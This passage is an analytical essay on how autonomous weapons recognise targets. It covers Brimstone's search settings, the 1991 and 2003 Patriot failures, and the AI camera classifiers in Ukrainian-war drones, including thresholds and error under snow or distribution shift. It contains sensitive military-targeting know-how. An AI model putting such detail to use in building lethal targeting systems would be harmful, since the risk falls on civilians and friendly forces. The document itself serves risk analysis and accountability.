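The Royal Air Force's Brimstone is a 50-kilogram missile that an aircraft can launch at vehicles the pilot can't see. Its settings are unusually well documented. Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a briefing to an American defence association, lists the data for each launch:

- the target's latitude, longitude and altitude
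- the distance at which the missile starts to search
- the distance at which it stops searching
- the distance at which it destroys itself
- the attack mode

The two search distances mark the near and far edges of the area, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a "kill box". They also limit the search time, because the missile flies forward continuously and can't wait over the box. If it has found nothing by the stop-search point, it flies on to the self-destruct point and explodes. The briefing gives no failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism.

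Between those points, a radar in the nose scans the ground to produce detailed images, which software compares with the vehicles it can recognise. In 2006 the list included tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. This profile is more complicated than a radio signal, but it has a similar gap, because the shape of a tank doesn't show whose it is.

The attack mode determines where each missile searches or which vehicle it engages. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In an area attack, 3 to 12 missiles each search a different part. In a column attack, 3 or 6 missiles fly along a line of vehicles, and each counts valid targets to find its own, such as the first or the third. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that the missiles' software also reduces the chance of two hitting the same vehicle. A counting error in a column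 attack could affect several missiles. If the software wrongly counted a bus as the second valid target, the missile meant for the second tank would hit the bus, and the others could hit vehicles the crew did not expect them to.

After a delay, vehicles are easier to find if they have to stay on a road. If a column travels at 30 kilometres per hour and the report of its position is ten minutes old, the vehicles could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. But if they have to stay on one road, they must be somewhere along a ten-kilometre stretch of it, and doubling the delay only doubles the length to search.

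In trials during 2005, the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets and scored 21 hits. That is a good result, but with so few firings the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%. The hit count also doesn't measure the risk to civilians that the missile will mistake a bus, lorry or tractor for a target. The briefing doesn't say how many such vehicles were on the test range.

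Mulholland also described plans to extend the software to sea targets, towns and man-made structures. The boats in the sea trials included a Boston Whaler and a Zodiac, which fishermen and tourists use as well as navies and militias. Such an update would change Brimstone's target class from one that is almost entirely military to one in which most matching objects are civilian. A search area suitable for tanks might then be much too large.

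Brimstone's designers intended it for use against Cold War armoured formations, and the manufacturer later added laser guidance, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. The missile remains in service, and crews can now also choose a particular vehicle, which someone marks with a laser beam so that the missile follows the reflection. The museum dates the first operational use to 2009 and lists later use in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria and Iraq, but the list doesn't show how often crews let the missile search by itself.

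The maker's sales material suggests why the laser mattered. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017) advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and adds that the fire-and-forget mode is "also available". MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) still lists that mode, along with a laser-only mode and one that combines laser and radar. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, of the British defence research company QinetiQ, wrote more generally that engineers still had significant technical problems to solve before anyone could be highly confident of using weapons with fully autonomous seekers under tight rules.

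Whether Brimstone counts as an autonomous weapon when it searches for targets itself depends largely on how a crew uses it. If a crew fires three missiles at a column it has just located, it has selected a specific group of targets, so the missiles would count as semi-autonomous. Firing twelve missiles into a large search area because tanks might be there is much closer to launching a Harpy, even though the missile and its software are the same.

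### The arithmetic of exposure

A simple calculation shows how much area and time limits can achieve. Let $d$ be the number of look-alike objects that the sensor encounters per square kilometre per hour. These are objects outside the permitted class that resemble something inside it. Let $A$ be the area, $T$ the time in hours, and $f$ the false-match rate, meaning the share of look-alikes that the system wrongly accepts as targets. The expected number of false matches is

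$$\lambda = d \times A \times T \times f$$

If each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. All the numbers in this table are invented, with $d$ fixed at 0.5:

| Settings | Area | Time | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 200 km² | 2 hours | 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| Narrow | 50 km² | 1 hour | 0.5% | 0.125 | 12% |
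| Narrow, in bad conditions | 50 km² | 1 hour | 5% | 1.25 | 71% |

With the wide settings, the system encounters 200 look-alikes and accepts one of them on average. Cutting the area to a quarter and the time to a half reduces the look-alikes to 25, so the expected number of errors falls by a factor of eight. The system encounters fewer lorries but is no better at telling one from a tank.

In the third row, dust, snow or an unfamiliar type of lorry has made the system ten times as likely to accept a look-alike. The narrow settings still reduce exposure by a factor of eight, but the higher error rate makes the risk greater than it was with the wide settings in good conditions. A commander who kept the wide settings in the bad conditions should expect ten false matches. The limits are still worth having, but they can't show that a strike is safe unless someone also knows the error rate in that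 day's conditions.

A longer flight alone can create many more opportunities for error. Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with HARM, an American anti-radar missile that is in the air for about four and a half minutes. They point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided missile. If the two weapons had identical seekers that searched the same amount of ground each minute for the whole flight, Harpy's 2.7 hours in the air would create 36 times as many opportunities for error.

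The formula treats look-alikes as evenly spread, which they rarely are. If a planner shrinks the box by removing an empty forest and keeps the village, the area may fall by half while the number of lorries hardly changes. A larger box over open desert could be safer than a small one over a road junction. Planners need to limit the number of look-alikes in the box, and its area is only a rough substitute for that number.

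Narrow limits also make a weapon less likely to find its target. If a tank could be anywhere in an area of 200 square kilometres, a 50-square-kilometre search box has a one in four chance of containing it. More recent information is the best way to avoid this trade-off. Halving the age of a position report reduces the area where a moving ship could be to a quarter, so the crew can set a much smaller search area without becoming more likely to miss the ship. The Navy's long effort to speed up its reports therefore helped protect neutral ships as well as find enemy ones.

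### Engagement caps and shared faults

An engagement cap, by contrast, limits the number of strikes even if recognition fails completely. Suppose the system in the narrow box accepts every look-alike it meets, producing 25 false matches in the hour. If the commander launched four munitions that can each strike once, there could be no more than four wrongful strikes. The cap is unusually dependable because this maximum can be worked out without knowing the error rate.

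The cap limits the number of strikes, but a single strike on a full bus can kill dozens of people. The harm also depends on the size of the warhead. CSIS gives Brimstone's as 6.3 kilograms, whereas the anti-ship Tomahawk carried 1,000 pounds, about seventy times as much. A cap also applies only to the weapons it covers. One RAF jet could carry 12 Brimstones, so a raid by four jets could involve 48 unless a commander limited the total for the raid.

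Caps matter most when many weapons share the same fault. Missiles from one production line run the same software and may carry the same faulty map. A recognition model that has learned a misleading feature, or a loss of satellite positioning, could also affect a whole group at once. The exposure table does not account for these shared causes, because its chance of at least one error is calculated as if errors were independent.

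Suppose that each of twelve missiles has a 5% chance of striking the wrong object. This invented figure can describe two very different situations:

| | Each missile errs independently | One shared fault affects all twelve or none |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful strikes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 46% | 5% |
| Chance of all twelve | practically zero | 5% |

The average is the same in both columns. With independent errors, a single wrongful strike is quite likely, but it is almost impossible for every missile to go wrong. With a shared fault, most launches go perfectly, but one in twenty produces twelve wrongful strikes. A commander who looked only at the average, or at a long run of successful launches, could easily miss the difference.

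The Tomahawk programme had an early example of a shared fault, though in navigation rather than target recognition. The land-attack version found its position by measuring the height of the ground below it and matching the measurements to a stored map. Hatch and colleagues describe a dispute over the first map on a test route in New England. The contractor used a few statistics, such as the roughness of the terrain, to estimate the chance of a wrong match at four in a million. William Spohn of the Johns Hopkins laboratory simulated flights along many paths across the map, found that some of the height profiles resembled each other, and put the chance at about 50%.

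The guidance system flew in a pod on an aircraft and got its position wrong on the first flight, on 14 April 1973. Over the next year and a half, it was wrong on seven of fifteen flights over that map. If the contractor had been right, the chance of even one failure in fifteen flights would have been about 1 in 17,000. Building more missiles, or more reliable ones, would not have helped, because every missile using the map would have had the same weakness. The programme learned to choose its map sites much more carefully.

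Shared faults also make test results look stronger than they are. If a fault appears only in snow, firing a thousand missiles in a desert reveals no more about it than firing one. The 22 Brimstones the RAF fired in trials are useful evidence about the conditions of those trials. Firing another 22 in the same conditions would add little evidence about other conditions, so it would be more useful to vary the terrain, weather and surrounding vehicles.

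A commander can also stagger the launches by firing one weapon, having a person check what it hit, and releasing the others only if the result was right. A fault that affects every missile would probably show up in the first strike, while eleven of the twelve were still on the aircraft. This works only if the commander can see the result, and in 1981 GAO listed damage assessment, along with ship identification, as an especially weak part of the Navy's over-the-horizon targeting. Staggering also gives up surprise, since the first explosion alerts the rest of the column, which can then scatter.

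## The Patriot air-defence failures of 1991 and 2003

An air-defence crew can rarely fire one missile, check what it hit and then decide about the rest, because an attack may be over in a minute or two. The US Army's Patriot system therefore leaves much of the target recognition to software. A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control van where two operators watch the screens. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

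Patriot failed in opposite ways in two wars against Iraq. In 1991 a battery did not fire at a missile that then killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

### A clock that fell a third of a second behind

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 28 dead and 97 wounded. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran's air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

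When a Patriot radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. The radar then processes only the echoes from that part of the sky, a window called the range gate. An echo inside the window confirms that the object is a Scud. If the window is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile's echo.

The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. After one hour the count stood at 36,000. The error arose when the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to convert it to seconds. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of that kind equals one tenth. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits to store one tenth, so it cut off the digits that did not fit.

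GAO doesn't print the stored value, but its figures match a register with 23 binary places, the remaining bit presumably being the sign. The closest the computer could then get to one tenth, when it simply cut off the extra digits, was 838,860 divided by $2^{23}$. The error on each tick was

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{10} - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}$$

After $h$ hours there had been $36{,}000 \times h$ ticks, so the calculated time was behind by

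$$E(h) = 36{,}000 \times h \times \varepsilon \approx 0.00343 \times h \text{ seconds}$$

At 100 hours this comes to 0.34 seconds. GAO's own figures show how far the window moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

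The system lost the ability to track a Scud at about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, so 687 metres implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a somewhat lower speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, which would have moved the window by about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large. A drift that affects two clock readings equally should almost vanish when the computer subtracts one from the other, so some part of the program must have used a time without the same error. GAO doesn't identify that part.

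### The time limit nobody set

Patriot's designers expected crews to run the system for only a few hours at one site before moving it, so that Soviet forces could not find it. They designed it to engage aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. After four hours of running, the window for such an aircraft would have moved by about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in fixed positions, ran at least one of them for days, and used them against missiles two and a half times as fast as those aircraft.

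Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to because they thought the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would stop tracking. Officials did not work this out. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

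The project office corrected the software and released it on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Nobody had set a limit on running time, although safe operation depended on one. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day.

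A time limit would have improved Patriot's performance as well as limiting its use, because the system was more accurate just after a restart. This is unusual (the timer on a mine, for example, doesn't affect whom the mine hits), and it depended on the fault being one that a restart could clear.

With a correct clock, the battery could have fired at the Scud, though perhaps without a good chance of stopping it. The Army's project manager had claimed that Patriot succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of the main documents behind the claim did not support it.

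### How automatic mode became normal

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard. But Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and the software has many more chances to misidentify an object.

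When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Scuds changed this, because an engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step. After 1991 the Army came to trust automatic mode much more widely, while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but it had little effect.

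Tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully fix the problem in later software and that operator training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, describes two permitted object classes. Patriot's main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal as HARM and Harpy do. Both friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down were outside these classes, but the software classified each as either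 a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile.

### A Tornado inside the missile class

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which shared information with American investigators.

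The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object electronically and got no answer. It met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, within the rules of engagement.

Patriot's criteria for recognising hostile missiles were one cause of the accident. They included flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification query. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

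An object class widens quickly when it covers missile threats from around the world. If one type of missile dives steeply at high speed and another approaches more slowly at a shallow angle, the class must include both, and each further type adds more combinations of speed, height and angle. The system can then classify a friendly jet as a missile if the jet resembles any one type on the list, even a type the enemy doesn't own.

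Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have been a separate check, but it failed too. Coalition aircraft carried IFF transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The battery could query in Mode 4, which is encrypted. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery's crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because their communications were poor.

The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. The inquiry also counted the absence of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if that part of the transponder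 still worked.

IFF protects friendly aircraft only while they can make themselves recognisable. Article 36 saw the same weakness in profiles for things a weapon must not hit, such as a red cross on an ambulance. When the Tornado's transponder went silent, the software treated the missing signal as evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

The crew had little contact with others who might have identified the aircraft correctly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider air traffic around them. The inquiry thought that if they had, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without taking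 account of the Patriot batteries and the likely paths of their missiles.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than ten seconds. These figures may measure different intervals, and the summary of the inquiry doesn't explain how investigators reached theirs. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But a crew who believed a missile was seconds away had no reason to wait, and their training had included little about false alarms.

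The American account put more weight on the aircraft. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British list of eight contributory factors, only one of which is the transponder fault, is more useful for anyone choosing settings in advance. Transponders will sometimes fail, so an object class is too broad for a busy sky if a friendly aircraft can fall into it whenever its transponder fails.

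### An American missile aimed at a Patriot

The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar, as Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reported. Nobody was hurt. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* suggested that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

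According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an unofficial account, the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to notice the mistake. Central Command's public statement doesn't mention this, so it remains uncertain.

HARM's target profile has the same gap as Harpy's, so its seeker could not distinguish an American radar from an Iraqi one. The F-16 pilot had to infer hostility from being tracked, just as the Patriot crew had inferred it from an approaching object that did not reply.

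Some pilots already regarded Patriot as an enemy. Trench Art's article on the F-16 incident quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots feared it more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to their aircraft, pilots made violent turns and called controllers to break the lock. The Air Force said the F-16 pilot had not known the radar belonged to a Patriot. One pilot was nonetheless pleased that there was one fewer radar to target them.

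### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby so that targets would be checked again before a Patriot fired. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, a precaution that failed on 2 April.

Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reconstructs what followed. An American early-warning aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them too, but its software listed them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the early-warning aircraft's. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area the battery was defending.

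The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one error appeared to confirm another. A first battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile. The operators at all three sites grew more confident that they were seeing the same real threat. But two batteries with similar radars and software cannot reliably confirm each other's reports, because the same fault can affect both. The early-warning aircraft, a more independent source, had correctly marked the jets as friendly.

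The battalion's tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley's 2017 account, the director meant only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher would engage at once. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. CNA adds that the director had not examined the track first. A few seconds later, the launcher fired two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

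In the terms used for autonomous weapons, this order activated the system, but the person who gave it thought activation was still to come. The standby setting put a human decision before the launch, but it also gave "ready" a second meaning that a busy officer could easily miss.

The accounts differ on what the software detected. CNA and Central Command say it misclassified the jet itself. Hawley says there was no object on the reported track, which investigators later blamed on interference between radars. In that version, the interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the launch crew probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

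Investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished NBC News story, quotes Central Command's finding that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but Central Command told The Washington Post that the case did not warrant disciplinary action.

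### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The board also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire cases. The first was that Mode 4 identification had worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) had also described electronic identification as having "low reliability". The second was that the various air-defence systems did not share and match their information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very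 much alone". The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically and crews were trained to trust it, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only two of them, or about 0.005%. But American batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of those engagements were against friendly aircraft.

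Suppose the software had mistaken one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. It would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been false. In a war with few friendly flights and hundreds of incoming missiles, the same software would produce mostly true alarms. How far a crew can trust an alarm therefore depends on the number of friendly flights relative to missiles, as well as on the software's accuracy.

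### What the military changed

Commanders reacted much more strongly to the F/A-18 shootdown than they had to the Tornado shootdown. Trench Art reports that they barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted codes. According to Hawley, the Air Force also took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence.

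The rule protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile can arrive before anyone has time to obtain permission to fire. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so no attack tested the rule. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

Britain's changes dealt mainly with identification and routes. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure triggers a warning. The inquiry asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The Defense Science Board also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor is a kind of area limit because it marks out airspace where crews should expect friendly traffic.

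The board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army developed a software package to correct many of the problems from 2003. It also tried out a larger coordination centre at battalion level, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. But in the 2006 trials of the software package, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017 instructors were teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but courses were not much longer and similar errors still appeared in tests.

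Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's public summary states whether the Army narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The publicly known remedies mostly gave people more information or more authority over the system. These would help a crew catch a false match but wouldn't stop the software from producing one.

### Whether a narrower class was worth the risk

In the crews' defence, the danger was real. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, and American commanders feared that some carried chemical warheads. A crew that holds fire against a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and be killed, leaving the troops behind it unprotected. Intelligence about Iraq's weapons could also have been incomplete, so limiting the object class to known Iraqi missiles might have let an unknown one through. Narrowing a class to reduce wrong strikes usually carries this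 risk.

This defence is much stronger for the ballistic-missile class than for the anti-radiation class. All nine successful American engagements were against ballistic missiles. The anti-radiation class produced no successful engagements in that war and led to the loss of the Tornado. The Army could not have been sure of this beforehand, but it knew that many aircraft from its own side would be returning to bases in Kuwait. It could have started with only the missile classes Iraq probably had and added others if evidence of them appeared.

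A narrower anti-radiation class would not have saved the F/A-18, because the software had put that jet in the ballistic-missile class. If interference had created a track that looked like a ballistic missile, any class wide enough to cover Iraqi missiles would probably have included that track too. The better safeguard in this case was information from outside Patriot, such as the friendly identification from the early-warning aircraft.

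### A person at the controls

People were supervising Patriot in both shootdowns. In the first, soldiers looked at a screen, sent a query and chose to fire, killing the Tornado's crew. In the second, the tactical director gave the order that released the missiles. The first shootdown would have met a rule requiring a human decision before each launch, and the second arguably would have too.

The soldiers had little basis for overruling the computer. They had been trained to believe its classification and had a minute at most to find evidence against it. The Army general who later asked for Hawley's study described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

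*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. It argues that doctrine, training and certification affect how much crews defer to a machine. It says efforts to reduce this deference can work, but that accidents remain possible, especially when operators are under stress.

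Giving the whole task back to people would not solve the problem either. CNA describes two American A-10 pilots who saw orange on vehicles near Basra in March 2003 and wondered whether it marked them as friendly. After a controller told them no friendly troops were near, they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier and wounding four others. CNA argues more broadly that armed forces prevent more mistakes by making decisions earlier, when there is time to check them, than by relying on whoever fires the weapon.

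Friendly fire still brings down aircraft. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. Patriot was suspected at first, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). The pilot ejected safely, and the military is still investigating.

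## Drones that recognise targets by camera in the war in Ukraine

Patriot's engineers wrote down the flight characteristics used to classify an object as an anti-radiation missile, so British investigators could later read the criteria and say they were too broad. Developers of a drone that recognises tanks by camera instead show a program thousands of pictures, and the program derives its own criteria, which nobody can simply read. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides use AI in their drones and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

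### A class made from examples

People first collect pictures, draw a box around each object and label it, for example as "tank" or "lorry". They then train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training software repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error.

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, reportedly runs a network called YOLOv5, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. YOLOv5 is a free program from 2020 whose small version has about seven million adjustable values. The standard download recognises 80 everyday classes, including cars, lorries, buses and people, but not tanks, so a weapons developer has to supply other labelled pictures.

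The people who label the training images make some decisions that a commander might expect to make. They could label an army's pickup truck "military vehicle" or "car", and the drone will follow their choice. A commander who sees only "military vehicle" on a menu would not know whether it includes army pickups.

The network may also learn to rely on different features from those a person would use. If most tanks in the training pictures stood on churned mud and most lorries on tarmac, the network would probably use the mud to tell them apart. It might then mistake a lorry in a muddy field for a tank. Testers could easily miss this if their test pictures came from the same collection.

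Developers can add variety to training images with computer-generated scenes. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described one Russian drone as "trained in virtual reality" in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). A simulator can easily show a tank from every angle, but a network trained this way may perform worse on real footage with mud, smoke and camera noise.

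A learned class covers far more targets than Harpy's list of radar signals. A camera can find a tank even when its engine is cold and its radios are off. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers recognition of armoured vehicles and howitzers very achievable because they look so different from anything else the drone is likely to see. But both armies also travel to the front in civilian vehicles, and a drone would struggle to identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

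### What a score means

For each object, a recognition network gives every class a score. Many networks produce a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$ and then use a formula called softmax to turn the raw numbers into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network is trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and artillery guns, and the camera passes over a combine harvester. Its raw outputs are 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for gun. The tank score is then 54.6 divided by 58.3, or 0.94. The network has no class for harvesters, so the formula divides the whole score among its three classes.

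If the raw numbers had been −2, −5 and −6, the tank score would still have been 0.94, because softmax uses only the differences between them. A score of 0.94 therefore means that the object resembled a tank much more than a lorry or a gun, though it may still have looked very little like a tank.

Developers can partly avoid this forced choice by adding a "none of these" class. YOLOv5 scores each class separately and can return no detections. An object absent from the training data can still get a high score if it shares enough features with one the model was trained on.

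Before the mission, someone also has to choose the threshold, the lowest score at which the drone may attack. The public version of YOLOv5 reports anything above 0.25 by default. That may be reasonable for counting cars, where a mistake does little harm. Raising the threshold narrows the target profile, but the drone then usually misses more targets.

In this invented example, the drone searches a valley that contains 10 tanks and 200 lorries:

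| Threshold | Tanks accepted | Lorries accepted | Share of accepted objects that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.5 | 16 | 37% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6 | 89% |
| 0.80, in snow | 5 | 20 | 20% |

In good weather, two out of three objects that score above the 0.80 threshold are tanks, compared with one in five in snow. The mix of objects matters too, as it did for Patriot's alarms. With only two tanks in the valley and no snow, the share of objects above the threshold that are tanks would fall from 67% to 29%.

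Developers can calibrate the scores so that about 90% of the test objects with a score of 0.9 belong to the class. This works for pictures similar to those in the test. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing amounts of blur or noise. The classifiers made more mistakes, and their scores became a worse guide to when they were wrong. Calibrating the scores on clean pictures beforehand did not solve the problem.

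### Snow, height and unfamiliar places

Also in 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues measured how much bad conditions hurt object detectors, the type of network that YOLOv5 belongs to. They distorted the photographs in three standard collections, one of them of street scenes, in 15 ways, including snow, fog, frost and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. On the distorted photographs, the performance of standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Adding artificially restyled pictures to the training data recovered a substantial part of the loss. Newer detectors are better, but the one reported in V2U appeared only a year after this test.

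A change of place or date can have a similar effect, even without bad weather or any attempt to deceive the system. WILDS, a set of tests that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes satellite photographs showing 62 kinds of buildings and land use. A network was trained on pictures taken before 2013. In the part of the world where it did worst, it correctly classified 49% of pictures from those years, but only 32% of pictures from 2016 onwards.

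These results come from civilian pictures, so they can't provide a false-match rate for a weapon. But they suggest that a good test result in summer is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform the next winter or on a different stretch of the front.

The higher a drone flies, the less of the camera's picture the target fills. If the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and records 1,920 pixels across, a seven-metre tank is about 116 pixels long from 100 metres directly above, but only 12 from 1,000 metres. At that size, a lorry of the same length might look almost identical.

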